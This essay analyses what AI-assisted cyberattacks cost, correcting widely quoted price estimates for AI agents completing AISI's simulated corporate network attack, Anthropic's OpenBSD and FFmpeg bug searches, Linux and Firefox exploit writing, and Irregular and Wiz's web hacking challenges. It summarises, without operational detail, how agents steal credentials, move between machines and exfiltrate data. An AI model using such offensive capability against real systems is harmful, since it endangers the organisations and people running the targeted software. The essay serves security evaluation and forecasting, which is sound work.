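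In a separate assessment, AISI's American counterpart, CAISI, also put GLM-5.2's hacking ability level with that of Opus 4.6, which had come out four months earlier. CAISI added that GLM-5.2 was still significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models. The agreement between two government institutes makes the four-month estimate more credible for GLM-5.2, but one model is not enough to establish how quickly others will follow.

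Z.ai trained the next version, GLM-5.3, specifically to find vulnerabilities. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that it scored 84.5% on a test of finding known vulnerabilities, ahead of two leading American models, Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. It ranked third among the models Z.ai tried on a test of writing exploits, behind the same two. These are the company's own results. Z.ai at first limited access to selected security partners, but this gave defenders very little time. noze's *GLM-5.3* reports that Z.ai published the model's parameters on 25 August, less than two weeks after the Axios article.

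The security company Semgrep tested how well GLM-5.3 finds flaws in code. *GLM-5.3 delivers Opus 4.8-level cybersecurity results at a fraction of the cost* reports that it matched the detection rate of Opus 4.8, an earlier leading model, for about a seventh of the cost. GLM-5.3's results varied from run to run for reasons Semgrep had not yet worked out. This variation matters to anyone who needs to search code thoroughly, but an attacker who needs just one flaw can tolerate more of it. The newest closed models were still better at detecting flaws.

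Another security company, Xint, reported the steepest fall in cost in any of these hacking tests. *The falling cost of a hack* tested seven publicly available models on finding one critical flaw in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. The flaw was real and was not in the models' training data. The best early model ran for 25 hours, at a cost of $350, without finding it. A model found it for $43 in July 2026, and another found it in 13 minutes for $4.24 in September.

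This is a single flaw, and Xint gains from alarming results because it sells software that searches for flaws. It also gives conflicting dates for the failed attempt, eight months ago in one passage and May in another. The $350 was spent on a failure, and nobody knows how much more that model would have needed, or whether it would ever have succeeded. The measurable fall is from $43 to $4.24 in about two months. If those prices leave out failed attempts, even that comparison may be between two lucky runs. The price covers only finding the flaw, not exploiting it.

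### From a rate to a waiting time

A rate of decline can be turned into an estimate of how long a price keeps someone out. Suppose an attack costs C dollars today, an attacker can spend B dollars, and the cost falls by a factor of r every year. After t years the attack costs C ÷ r^t. Setting that equal to B and solving for t gives

t = ln(C/B) / ln(r)

where ln is the natural logarithm. Take an attack that costs $20,000 and an attacker with $200. The cost has to fall a hundredfold, and ln(100) is about 4.61. If costs fall 10 times a year, ln(10) is about 2.30, so the attacker waits two years. A criminal group with $2,000 would wait one year.

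| Fall per year | Wait with $2,000 | Wait with $200 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.7 times | 4.3 years | 8.7 years |
| 5 times | 1.4 years | 2.9 years |
| 10 times | 1 year | 2 years |
| 13 times | 0.9 years | 1.8 years |
| 50 times | 0.6 years | 1.2 years |

At the rates of decline that seem most reasonable for a fixed task, the person with $200 would wait two to three years to afford an attack that starts at $20,000. "Within months" is therefore an exaggeration in this case, unless costs fall as fast as token prices once did. It is a fair description for an attacker who can almost pay already. Someone with $5,000 would wait less than a year even if costs fell only fivefold a year.

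An error in the starting price has a fairly small effect on the wait. If the attack costs $2,000 instead of $20,000, the wait is one year shorter if prices fall tenfold a year. An error in the rate of decline can matter more. For the attacker with $200, the waits under Zhu's rate and Gundlach's lower one differ by nearly six years. The rate for hacking is therefore worth arguing about, but nobody yet has a long series of prices for it.

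The formula also relies on costs falling smoothly. In Zhu's data, half of the total decline came in two months, February and September 2025, when cheap new models such as DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5 nano entered his sample. A cost barrier can hold for half a year and then disappear when one company releases one model. Defenders who plan around an average waiting time could have less time than they expect.

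AISI's gap of 4 to 7 months is the time until an open-weight model can do what a closed model could do, regardless of cost. For the short tasks, the later model was also cheaper, so there was no further wait for the price to fall. For a long attack, an attacker may have to wait for an open-weight model that can do it and then wait again until that model is cheap enough to run.

### The newest work gets dearer

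Although matching earlier results became cheaper, Gundlach and colleagues found that running a benchmark on the leading models of the day became 3 to 18 times more expensive each year, because the models were larger and reasoned at greater length. OpenAI spent about $3,000 per task on one set of visual puzzles when it tested its o3 model at a high setting.

The cost of a given attack can fall while the cost of the most advanced attack rises. Suppose the most advanced attack today costs $20,000, its cost falls by a factor of 10 each year, and each year's most advanced attack costs 3 times as much as the previous year's. In two years, today's attack will cost $200 and the newest one will cost $180,000. Whether people think hacking with AI is getting more exclusive or will soon be possible for anyone will depend on whether they look only at the newest attacks or follow today's.

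Replying to Ord's worry about the cost of running models, Epoch AI explains why new abilities tend to use more tokens. Training by trial and error lets models do things they previously could not do at any budget, largely because it teaches them to use longer outputs well. Harder tasks also often need more steps.

A person with a fixed budget still benefits from progress, though sometimes less than the headlines suggest. When Gundlach and colleagues held the cost of a run constant, scores on science questions improved about half as fast as without that limit. In software repair and mathematics, rising spending explained much less of the progress. Hacking is probably more like software repair than like answering science questions, since it also involves reading code, changing something and running it to see what happens.

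Redwood Research's finding that the tasks models can complete affordably keep getting longer also supports this case. To estimate the length of these tasks, it fitted two curves. One gives the chance that a model completes a task, which falls as tasks get longer. The other gives the chance that a completed task stays under a cost cap, which rises with length. Multiplying the two gives the chance that a model completes a task within the cap. But the cap was a fraction of what a human would cost for the same task, so it rose with task length, unlike the budget of an attacker who has $200 in total.

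The falling price of old attacks therefore matters more for targets that are slow to update their software. If a company fixes the flaws that last year's models could find, attackers need something newer, which costs more. But if a hospital or a small supplier still runs the same software two years later, an attacker can use a once-expensive method for perhaps a hundredth of its original price.

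## How a token budget was reported as the price of a network attack

How long a price keeps an attacker out depends on where the price starts. The most frequently quoted starting price, Breunig's $12,500 for one attempt at a network attack, is probably about thirty times too high. Breunig multiplied a token limit by the price of the most expensive kind of token. Economists at the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves the world's central banks, later made a milder version of the same mistake.

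### Ten attempts at a simulated network

AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, published on 13 April 2026, reported the results of ten attempts at "The Last Ones", the institute's simulated corporate network of about 20 machines. Crosley (2026) outlines the attack in *Cybersecurity Is Proof of Work*. The agent starts on one ordinary machine, without any passwords. It has to explore the network, steal login details, move from machine to machine, get through the system that builds the company's software, and copy out an internal database.

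Each attempt had a limit of 100 million tokens. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish all 32 steps, which it did in 3 of its 10 attempts. AISI gave no price for the attempts. Its chart plots the steps completed against "total token spend", which is measured in tokens, not dollars.

Other models soon finished the range. In May, AISI reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview had finished it in 6 of 10 attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. According to CAISI (2026), four publicly released closed models had finished it by 23 July, the best two in 6 and 7 of 10 attempts. The open-weight model, Kimi K3, had finished it in 1 of 10.

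### How $12,500 spread

Breunig published his essay the day after AISI's April report. Mythos Preview's output price was $125 per million tokens, so an attempt using 100 million tokens cost $12,500, and ten attempts cost $125,000. He didn't mention the input price, which was a fifth as high, or the discount for cached input.

His calculation is correct only if every token in the budget was an output token. The model would have had to write about 75 million words in a single attempt and read nothing, not even the results of its own commands. An attempt could therefore have cost at most $12,500 at those prices.

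Earlier AISI figures already gave reason to doubt the reported price. AISI's April report refers readers to the institute's earlier post on longer runs, in which every run with a 50-million-token limit cost less than $60. Doubling $60 for the larger limit, and multiplying by five in case Mythos Preview cost five times as much as the models in those tests, gives about $600. The reported price was about twenty times that. This is only a rough check, because the earlier tasks were narrower than a whole network attack, but the gap was large enough that it should have made people suspicious.

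Crosley wrote about the range on the same day as Breunig and put "$12,500 a Run" in his title, treating the figure as what the evaluation had cost. He corrected this on 2 October, nearly six months later, in a rewritten post that lists his earlier mistakes. Digital Today, a South Korean news site, reported that all ten tests together would cost about $12,500, a tenth of Breunig's total, although it quoted the same token limit and prices. This error happened to bring its price per attempt, $1,250, closer to the likely true cost.

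One commentator, Bowley, did start from the price of a real run. His *AI “Watershed Moment” or expensive pen tester?* took the figure from the AISI paper that described the range and tested earlier models on it. Bowley says the best Opus 4.6 run in that paper cost about $80 and took about 10 hours. If he quotes it correctly, a price per run was already public when Breunig made his estimate.

Bowley then estimated about $880 for a Mythos Preview run. The higher list price accounts for a fivefold increase, from $80 to $400. The rest was his allowance for using 2.2 times as many tokens, because the later steps are harder. But the $80 run had already used 100 million tokens, which was also the limit for Mythos Preview, so Mythos Preview could not have used more, though its tokens could have been of a more expensive kind.

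### What the BIS economists assumed

In *A Mythos moment?*, a BIS bulletin published in July, Aldasoro, Auer and colleagues (2026) put the cost of a full attack using Mythos Preview at $5,000 to $10,000. They estimated about a fifth of that for other frontier models, such as Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, and as little as $50 to $100 for cheaper models such as Grok or DeepSeek.

They did distinguish input from output, and explained that the price depends on the balance between them. The balance they had in mind can be worked out from their range. If y million of the 100 million tokens are output and the rest are ordinary input, the cost in dollars is

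25 × (100 − y) + 125 × y = 2,500 + 100y

Setting this equal to 5,000 gives y = 25, and 10,000 gives y = 75. The estimate therefore requires a quarter to three quarters of the tokens to be output tokens. For an agent, the true share is usually tiny, and it was about half of one percent in the invented session in the first section.

Running time makes the assumption look even less likely. If a run takes about 10 hours, as Bowley reports for Opus 4.6, the agent would have to write almost 700 tokens every second to reach 25 million, much faster than models of this kind usually write. Several copies working at once could write that fast, but there is no sign in AISI's description that its agent worked that way.

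Aldasoro and colleagues also wrote that a full attack "consumes" about 100 million tokens, but that figure was AISI's limit, according to the note under their chart. They left out the cost of failed runs, although Mythos Preview failed in seven of its ten. This omission partly offsets the other mistakes.

On 30 July, ABA Banking Journal's *BIS* (2026), a short news item for American bankers, reported that launching an attack costs from $50 to $10,000, depending on the model. It left out the estimate's caveats, including the 100 million tokens and the balance between input and output, so its readers could not check the numbers.

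### What AISI's runs cost

On 17 July, AISI had published prices for runs on its ranges in its comparison of open-weight and closed models. A 100-million-token run cost about $85 with either Opus 4.5 or Opus 4.6. AISI estimated $46 for GLM-5.2 and $1.19 for DeepSeek V4-Pro. The BIS bulletin cites AISI's reports from April but not this comparison.

The gap is large for every kind of model both sources cover. A fifth of the bulletin's estimate for Mythos Preview is $1,000 to $2,000, which is 12 to 24 times AISI's price for the two Opus models. For DeepSeek, even the bulletin's lowest figure is 42 times too high, if it is for a model priced like V4-Pro.

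A bill of $85 for 100 million tokens works out to $0.85 per million. On these Opus models, Anthropic charges $5 per million for ordinary input, the cheapest kind of uncached token, which is about six times that average. Anthropic's half-price rate for work that customers submit in bulk and collect later would still leave input at $2.50. Only cached input, at $0.50, is cheap enough to explain the bill.

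The same prices limit what the mix can have been. Suppose that a run used all 100 million tokens and that r million of them were cached input. Every other token cost at least $5 per million, so

0.50 × r + 5 × (100 − r) ≤ 85

which means that r is at least 92.2. More than 92% of the tokens must have been cached input. Output is at its highest if all the remaining tokens were output, and even then it comes to only 1.4 million tokens, or 1.4% of the total. The BIS economists assumed at least 25%.

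AISI did not publish the actual split, but this one would fit:

| Token class | Tokens | Price per million | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cached input | 96.8 million | $0.50 | $48.40 |
| New input, written to the cache | 2.4 million | $6.25 | $15.00 |
| Output | 0.8 million | $25.00 | $20.00 |
| Total | 100 million | | $83.40 |

Other splits would also fit, but this one is close to what the agent loop produces in the invented session. It also implies a believable speed, since 0.8 million output tokens over 10 hours is about 22 tokens per second.

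Breunig's estimate of $12,500 charged all 100 million tokens at Mythos Preview's output price. In this mix, 99.2 million of them are input tokens, and charging those at the ordinary input price lowers the total to $2,580. Applying the cache prices lowers it further, to about $417. Treating input as output therefore inflated the estimate about fivefold, and ignoring the cache inflated it by a further factor of about six.

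Even an attacker who got no benefit from caching would have paid about half the lowest BIS estimate. But caching can work badly in practice. In *The Rise of Affordable Models*, XBOW, which sells automated security testing, compared several cheap models at hacking web applications. Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 gave poor value for money, mostly because the service running the preview version rarely reused cached text. XBOW expects that to improve. For now, two people who use the same number of tokens on the same job can pay very different amounts, depending on who runs the model.

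### An estimate for Mythos Preview

Mythos Preview's input and output prices were both five times those of Opus 4.5 and 4.6. If its cache prices were also five times as high and it used a similar mix of tokens, a full-length run would have cost about $425, five times the $85 for Opus. This estimate does not depend on the split in the table above, because any mix that costs $85 on Opus would cost $425 at five times the prices.

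Ten attempts at $425 each cost $4,250, and three succeeded, so the expected cost per success is about $1,400. The next table gives the cost per success for the other estimates and for the newer version of Mythos Preview, which finished 6 times in 10.

| Basis of the estimate | Cost per run | Cost per success at 3 in 10 | Cost per success at 6 in 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breunig | $12,500 | $41,700 | $20,800 |
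| Aldasoro and colleagues | $5,000 to $10,000 | $16,700 to $33,300 | $8,300 to $16,700 |
| Bowley | $880 | $2,900 | $1,500 |
| AISI's Opus price, multiplied by five | $425 | $1,400 | $700 |

The $425 is an estimate, and nobody seems to have published the actual cost. Crosley checked AISI's reports up to the start of October 2026 and found no price for any run that finished the range. He also multiplied the Opus price by five and concluded that a Mythos Preview run cost a few hundred dollars.

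Mythos Preview may have produced more output per input token than Opus did, which would raise the cost. With four times the output in the illustrative mix, a run would cost about $710 and each success about $2,400. A successful run may also have used far fewer than 100 million tokens, which would lower the cost. Neither change would bring the cost close to Breunig's figure.

The success rate is a bigger source of uncertainty than the price. With 3 successes in 10, a standard 95% confidence interval for the true rate is about 7% to 65%. At $425 a run, the expected cost per success could be from about $650 to $6,400. The newer version's higher success rate may be partly luck for the same reason.

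Two other prices, both from AISI and cited by Crosley, suggest that hundreds of dollars is the right scale. GPT-5.5 spent $1.73 solving a reverse-engineering challenge (working out how a program functions without its source code) that had taken an expert about 12 hours. In an exercise on a staging copy of AISI's research platform, a frontier model found a five-step attack route for less than £150 in tokens. Neither task is as long as the range, and each price covers a single job and leaves out any failed attempts.

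Bowley used his estimate to argue that a human expert would be cheaper than the model. He assumed the expert would need 14 hours at $125 to $190 an hour, or $1,750 to $2,625, against at least $2,900 for the model. Without his allowance for extra tokens, the model costs about $1,300 per success and is cheaper than the expert. AISI's April report also estimates that a human would need 20 hours, which would raise the expert's cost to between $2,500 and $3,800. The model could still be more expensive because the success rate is so uncertain, but that conclusion no longer follows from Bowley's numbers.

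### What the same run would cost on later models

Anthropic's price cuts since April also lower this bill. Mythos 5 cost less than half as much per token as its predecessor, Mythos Preview, and the next two versions had much cheaper cached input. The table shows the cost of the illustrative mix of 100 million tokens on each model, using the same cache price assumptions as the earlier sections.

| Model | Cached input, per million | Written to the cache, per million | Output, per million | Bill for 100 million tokens |
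|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | $2.50 | $31.25 | $125 | $417 |
| Mythos 5 | $1.00 | $12.50 | $50 | $167 |
| Mythos 5.1 | $0.25 | $12.50 | $50 | $94 |
| Mythos 5.2 | $0.20 | $10.00 | $40 | $75 |

So a run that probably cost a little over $400 in April would cost about $75 at the prices in force by November. Both figures are for the same number of tokens, which may not produce the same result, and Crosley had found no results from AISI's ranges later than July. Only vetted organisations can buy the Mythos models, so most attackers cannot buy tokens at these prices.

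Cheaper caching also raises output's share of the bill, from about a quarter on Mythos Preview to over two fifths on Mythos 5.2. Multiplying the whole token budget by the output price would still greatly overstate the bill. For Mythos 5.2 it would give $4,000, about 53 times the estimated bill, compared with 30 times for Mythos Preview.

### How the error affected the argument

Breunig's figure made attacks look expensive. An attacker who expected to pay $41,700 for each success would need substantial funding, while $1,400 is about the price of a good laptop. The correction removes one of the most striking numbers supporting the view that token costs keep most people away from this kind of attack. It does not undermine Breunig's own thesis that security becomes a spending race.

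The error also distorts forecasts of when a given attacker could afford the attack. Using the formula from the previous section, a starting price 29 times too high adds ln(29) ÷ ln(r) years to the wait, where r is the factor by which costs fall each year. If costs fall by a factor of 5 to 13 each year, a forecaster who started from $12,500 would predict a date 1.3 to 2.1 years too late.

The correction strengthens the BIS economists' conclusion, at least for networks as weakly protected as AISI's. They wrote that the costs of mounting an attack "are not prohibitive", and that less sophisticated attackers will find it easier to join in as costs fall. They put the cost at $5,000 to $10,000 an attack, whereas the corrected figure is a few hundred dollars a run.

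They also priced an attack using DeepSeek, one of the cheapest models, at $50 to $100, but DeepSeek V4-Pro had not completed the attack at any price. On AISI's range it did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was released seven months earlier and was not among the best models at hacking even then. The Decoder, a news site about AI, reported AISI's much lower prices correctly but concluded that they make attacks with open-weight models cheap and easier to scale. That may be true of the short tasks that these models solved every time, but the runs on the range that cost $1.19 and $46 never reached the end.

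Among open-weight models, a low price would matter most for Kimi K3, because it finished the attack in one of its ten attempts, but CAISI gives no prices for those attempts. If each had cost $46, AISI's estimate for GLM-5.2, the one success would have taken about $460 of computing. One success is too few to rely on, and the same confidence interval would put the expected cost of a success anywhere between about $100 and $18,000.

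## How one bug search came to be quoted at $50 and at $20,000

The $50 and $20,000 figures are real costs, rounded up, from the same experiment, unlike Breunig's $12,500, which was never the cost of an actual run. Anthropic used Mythos Preview to look for flaws in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. One run cost under $50, and about a thousand runs together cost under $20,000.

### A thousand runs on OpenBSD

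Carlini and colleagues put the software in a container with no internet access and ran the model there using Anthropic's coding agent. The prompt amounted to a request to find a security vulnerability. The model could read the code, run it and test suspected bugs. To stop hundreds of copies from finding the same bug, the researchers told each one to concentrate on a different file. They had already asked the model to rate every file from 1 to 5 for how likely it was to contain an interesting flaw, and they started with the highest-rated files. Finally, another copy of the model checked each bug report and filtered out the unimportant ones.

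The search turned up the 27-year-old flaw that antirez later used as his example, along with several dozen other findings. The run that found that flaw cost under $50. The middle row below assumes that "several dozen" means 36.

| What the price covers | Calculation | Price |
|---|---|---|
| The run that found the most serious flaw | one run | under $50 |
| Each finding, if there were 36 | $20,000 ÷ 36 | about $550 |
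| The most serious flaw, if nothing else counts | $20,000 ÷ 1 | under $20,000 |

The middle price is useful to a maintainer who wants to fix every bug found, and it would drop to about $330 if there were 60 findings. The $20,000 figure is closer to what an attacker would pay if only a serious flaw were useful, while the $50 figure makes sense only in hindsight.

Even the $20,000 isn't quite an expected cost per success, because that measure assumes that all runs are alike. These runs searched different files, and most of the money went on files that didn't contain the flaw. Someone who already knew the right file could have searched it several times. If one run in five succeeded, at $50 a run, finding the flaw would have cost about $250. An attacker who needed only one flaw could also have stopped after finding it, possibly well before the thousandth run, since the most promising files were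 searched first.

The average run cost at most about $20, so the successful one may have cost more than twice the average. The true ratio is unknown because Anthropic gives only upper limits for both costs. In Irregular's challenges, by contrast, successful runs were cheaper than average. The difference may arise because an agent that found nothing in its OpenBSD file could report that and stop, while one that found something went on to write a demonstration and instructions for reproducing it.

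The flaw is also more limited than its fame suggests. It lets someone repeatedly crash any OpenBSD machine that responds over TCP, the basic protocol for internet connections. That could bring down a company's network, but it doesn't give the attacker access to the machines. Since this was the most serious flaw in the search, the other findings probably didn't include a way to break in from outside either. The $20,000 search would therefore have been of little use to someone who wanted to steal data.

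### Why finding and exploiting need separate prices

Carlini and colleagues give three more prices, one for another search and two for writing exploits.

| Job | Starting point | Cost | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search of OpenBSD | source code | under $20,000 | a remote crash and several dozen other findings |
| Search of FFmpeg | source code | about $10,000 | several flaws, including one 16 years old |
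| First Linux exploit | one known flaw | under $1,000 | full control, for someone already on the machine |
| Second Linux exploit | two known flaws | under $2,000 | full control, for someone already on the machine |

FFmpeg is a program that many online services use to process video. Anthropic spent about $10,000 on several hundred runs. If there were 500, each run cost roughly $20, similar to the cost per run for OpenBSD. The researchers thought it would be hard to turn the 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg into a working exploit.

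The two Linux exploits took half a day and just under a day. Anthropic gave the model a list of 100 known flaws from 2024 and 2025, and the model picked 40 that looked exploitable. It tried to write an exploit for each, and more than half of the attempts succeeded. The published prices cover two successes that the researchers chose because they demonstrated the model's abilities, so these may have cost more than a typical success. The prices also appear to exclude failed attempts. If failures cost about as much as successes, the expected cost per success is less than double the published price, or under $2,000 for one exploit and under $4,000 for the other.

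These prices don't include finding the flaws, which were already public and had been fixed for over a year. An attacker whose target runs out-of-date software pays only for the exploit, but attacking an up-to-date machine also means paying to find a new flaw. Both Linux exploits require existing access to the machine and a special permission that most well-secured systems don't grant.

In a single search, Anthropic's Mythos Preview found a 17-year-old flaw in FreeBSD and wrote an exploit that gives anyone on the internet full control of a server running its file-sharing service. The search took several hours and covered hundreds of files. Anthropic published no price for it, but at the OpenBSD rate of up to $20 a file, 200 files would cost up to $4,000 and 900 would cost up to $18,000. This rough estimate is probably the closest available to a price for a complete break-in using a newly found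 flaw. However, this exploit was unusually easy to write, because several of FreeBSD's usual defences didn't apply to that piece of code.

The cost of an exploit depends heavily on the target. Heelan paid about $50 for his hardest exploit, which targeted the small program QuickJS, while the Linux exploits cost up to $2,000.

The choice of model matters even more. Anthropic's earlier model, Opus 4.6, was good at finding flaws, but in several hundred attempts it turned flaws in Firefox's JavaScript engine into working exploits only twice. When Anthropic repeated the experiment with Mythos Preview, the model succeeded 181 times. The experiment left out some of the browser's defences. Mythos Preview cost five times as much per token, but if the two models made the same number of attempts and used similar numbers of tokens, each of its exploits cost about 18 times less.

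It's much less clear that this holds for finding flaws. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) examined finding flaws and writing exploits separately. It combined about fifteen benchmarks, mostly of exploit writing, into one index, on which Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% confidence interval 3 to 13 months). It found no benchmark for finding flaws in source code that still left room for improvement, so it counted the serious vulnerabilities published by 21 organisations. The count was 142% above its 2025 level in April 2026 and 262% above it in May.

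Funding for finding flaws also rose greatly in those months. Anthropic had promised up to $100 million in usage credits to organisations checking important software, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with that much funding. The maintainers of curl, a heavily checked program for transferring data, had already used several AI scanners when they tried Mythos Preview, which found one minor flaw. Epoch AI concluded that the model was clearly better than earlier ones at writing exploits, but that its advantage in finding flaws on a fixed budget was uncertain. That advantage may lie mostly in raising fewer false alarms and better judging which flaws matter.

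*Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?*, a forum essay by a penetration tester (someone paid to break into systems to test them), is more confident about the model's ability to find flaws. It cites Firefox, whose developers fixed 423 security flaws in April 2026, 271 of them attributable to Mythos Preview. But nobody can work out a price per flaw without knowing how much the search cost. The essay's evidence on exploits is stronger. In a test using 41 real flaws in Chrome's V8 engine, Mythos Preview reached the highest level of control on 16 to 18, while GPT-5.5 reached it on one or two. GPT-5.5 is cheaper to run, but it would have to be between 8 and 18 times cheaper per attempt to match Mythos Preview's cost per exploit.

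### Misreadings in both directions

The online article *Claude Mythos* is subtitled "The $50 Discovery That Changed Cybersecurity Economics". It correctly puts the cost of the run that found the OpenBSD flaw at about $50, but doesn't mention the other runs or the $20,000. It concludes that Mythos Preview has removed the expense that used to keep most criminals from finding dangerous flaws.

The article also puts the $50 flaw next to "a full exploit chain for under a thousand". The two figures can't be added to get the price of a complete attack, about $1,050, because the flaw was in OpenBSD, while the exploit was for Linux and started from a flaw that somebody else had already found.

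Stanislav Fort, the founder and chief scientist of the security company AISLE, made the opposite mistake. He wrote in *System Over Model* that a model costing $0.20 per million input tokens had found essentially the same FreeBSD flaw that Anthropic had described "with a quoted price tag in the tens of thousands of dollars". Anthropic quoted no price for the FreeBSD flaw. The closest figures it gave were the totals for its searches of OpenBSD and FFmpeg, each of which produced many findings. Fort was also comparing a price per token with the cost of a whole search.

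Arguments that a cost like this keeps attackers out are usually less specific. Beare makes one in Compare the Cloud without saying how much it would cost to search widely, but the cost of the OpenBSD search allows a rough estimate. At up to $20,000 each, searches of a hundred projects of that size would cost up to $2 million, though an attacker interested in only one project would pay for only one search.

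### Small models that already knew where to look

Shortly after Anthropic's announcement, Fort claimed in *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos* that small models had found the same flaws for a thousandth of the price. If that were true, both the $50 and the $20,000 figures would be far too high. The Decoder covered the claim under the headline *The myth of Claude Mythos crumbles*.

Fort gave each of eight models only the function that contained the FreeBSD flaw, explained that it handled data from the network, and asked for an assessment, so the models didn't have to search for anything. All eight found the flaw in a single reply, without tools. It was a buffer overflow, in which a program copies more data into a space than the space can hold. Such flaws are common enough that the models' training data probably included many examples.

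The OpenBSD flaw was much harder for the models, even though the prompt included a strong hint at the overflow antirez describes, an instruction to consider how the code compares numbers that have wrapped around. One of the eight models worked out the whole problem, Kimi K2 got part of it, and Qwen3 32B described the code as "robust".

A reader then gave one of the models the repaired version of the FreeBSD function, and it still reported a flaw. Fort repeated this test with more models and published the results. Six models assessed the repaired code three times each, and 12 of the 18 answers wrongly reported a vulnerability. Only one model, GPT-OSS-120b, was right every time on both versions. If a model reports a vulnerability whether or not the code has one, its report on the flawed version is weak evidence that it found the bug.

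The thousandfold difference is therefore in the price per token, not in the cost of finding a flaw. Fort acknowledged that his results were an upper limit on what the models would achieve if they had to search for themselves. He argued that a good system would narrow the search before handing code to a model. But narrowing the search also costs money, and Anthropic spent most of its $20,000 on the equivalent of that work.

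Semgrep's *Needles and haystacks* (2026) tested how much the narrowing helped. It gave five models, including three leading closed ones, a simple prompt to find the vulnerability in a file, with eight attempts each. When given the whole file, no model found the OpenBSD flaw in full, and GPT-5.4 came closest on FreeBSD, naming the right function and part of the problem in two attempts. When given only the function with the FreeBSD flaw, all three closed models identified the kind of bug every time. On the OpenBSD function, Opus 4.6 recognised all three parts of the problem in only one of eight attempts. Even the most expensive models in the test depended heavily on being told where to look.

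Fort's second study is a fairer comparison because he searched whole systems. His program, nano-analyzer, has a cheap model write a short security briefing on each file, use the briefing to look for flaws, and then review its own findings over several rounds. He ran it on the FreeBSD kernel, the core of the system, which has about 35,000 files. He also scanned OpenBSD's kernel and tested six models on known flaws. All of this cost under $100 in model use, or less than a cent per file, compared with up to $20 for each of Anthropic's runs on OpenBSD.

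FreeBSD's maintainers confirmed some of the bugs the scan found, and its security team was investigating another that appeared to be about 26 years old. In a separate test on the file containing Anthropic's FreeBSD flaw, the cheapest OpenAI model found the flaw in two of three attempts, and GPT-OSS-120b found it in all three. Both correctly judged the repaired version safe every time. Semgrep's models did worse on whole files, probably because they had a simple prompt, while Fort's models had instructions designed for this kind of flaw and several rounds of review.

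But the $100 and the $20,000 paid for different things. After nano-analyzer reviewed its own findings for FreeBSD, hundreds remained, many of them wrong. Fort used coding assistants to help check the 30 to 40 that the program rated highest, but his list of what the $100 covered doesn't mention this work. In *System Over Model, Tested*, clearbluejar ran the program on about 50 files with small open-weight models and found the FreeBSD flaw on a second try, but among many false alarms.

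Fort also scanned the OpenBSD kernel that contained the 27-year-old flaw, but he doesn't claim that the scan found it. His results show that cheap models can find fairly simple flaws for a small fraction of Anthropic's cost. They don't show this for subtle flaws, and he didn't test whether the models could write working exploits. *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?* points out that AISLE sells an AI system for finding vulnerabilities, which gives it a reason to play down the importance of the model. Semgrep also sells code-scanning tools, so neither company is neutral.

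Even so, as Semgrep points out, a cheap model that needs several attempts can be a sensible choice if somebody can sort its real findings from its mistakes.

### Nine hacked websites and $100,000

The other comparison, between attacks costing under $50 and human work costing about $100,000, comes from Irregular's *Testing AI Agents on Web Security Challenges*, a joint study with the security company Wiz. Irregular and Wiz built ten websites with flaws based on real hacks, including hacks of a major bank and an airline, and hid a secret text in each. Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had to break in and retrieve the text, and all three succeeded on the same nine sites.

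| Challenge | Model cost per success | Bounty |
|---|---|---|
| App-building platform | under $1 | none listed |
| Airline | under $1 | $3,000 |
| Exposed database | under $1 | none listed |
| Domain registrar | $1 to $10 | $5,000 |
| Logistics company | under $1 | $18,000 |
| Fintech company | under $1 | $2,000 |
| Gaming company | $1 to $10 | $27,500 |
| Secrets in public code | not solved | $12,000 |
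| Bank | under $1 | $4,800 |
| Router company | $1 to $10 | $20,000 |

The costs include failed runs. Six successes at under $1 and three at no more than $10 come to less than $36, so "under $50" is a fair total for all nine.

Richard Frost of Armata Cyber Security, writing about the study, compared the $50 with "a human team costing around $100 000". The study lists model costs and bounties, the rewards that companies pay people for reporting flaws, but no labour costs. The eight bounties add up to $92,300, the only total in the study near $100,000, so Frost's figure almost certainly comes from them. That total includes $12,000 for the challenge that the models failed, and without it the bounties add up to $80,300.

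Companies generally pay larger bounties for flaws that could do them more damage, and somebody might earn $20,000 for an afternoon's work or nothing for a month's. The amounts therefore reflect the value of a flaw more than the cost of finding it. Like the $50 figure for OpenBSD, the list also covers only searches that succeeded, so it leaves out the time people spent on websites where they found nothing.

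In the study's one comparison of people and AI on a real incident, the person did better. Wiz was investigating how an attacker had got into a customer's system. An AI agent started with three web directories from an earlier scan, worked for about an hour and issued roughly 500 commands without finding the answer. A human investigator ran a broader scan and found an exposed login page with a default password in about five minutes. At the $125 to $190 an hour that Bowley assumed for an expert, those five minutes would cost $10 to $16.

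The low model costs still matter because anyone who already suspects a particular website of having a common flaw can test it for a few dollars. But every site in the study had a flaw, and the agent could confirm success by retrieving the hidden text. On the three harder challenges, a run cost about $2 and succeeded 30% to 60% of the time. If one real website in a hundred had such a flaw, and half the runs on flawed sites succeeded, each success would cost about $400.

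Irregular and Wiz also had the agents search the entire domain that hosted the challenges, without naming a target. The agents solved fewer challenges, and each success cost 2 to 2.5 times as much, though still under $10. Searching real websites would probably cost more, because that domain had unusually many flaws for its size. The headline of CTech's *Wiz and Irregular find AI can crack complex targets* says the models cracked the targets for a few dollars "but only with human guidance".

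## What attackers can afford, and who pays for the tokens

A token price keeps an attacker out if the attack costs more than it is likely to bring in, or if the attacker can't raise the money to start. Breaking into one of Irregular and Wiz's test websites cost a few dollars, but even that would be wasted on a site with nothing worth stealing. A gang expecting a six-figure ransom might consider $20,000 a bargain. Activists and spies aren't after money, so only the second reason applies to them.

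### When a small target becomes worth attacking

Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits*, put a profit-seeking attacker's calculation into one line:

value = profit per victim × number of victims − cost of finding the vulnerability and building the exploit

The up-front cost of an exploit is the same whether it hits ten people or a million, so attackers have preferred popular software even though it is usually better protected. A program with 10,000 users is probably cheaper to attack than one with 10 million, but not a thousand times cheaper. Carlini and colleagues estimate that if an exploit costs even $1,000 up front, the software needs at least several thousand users for the attacker to expect any profit.

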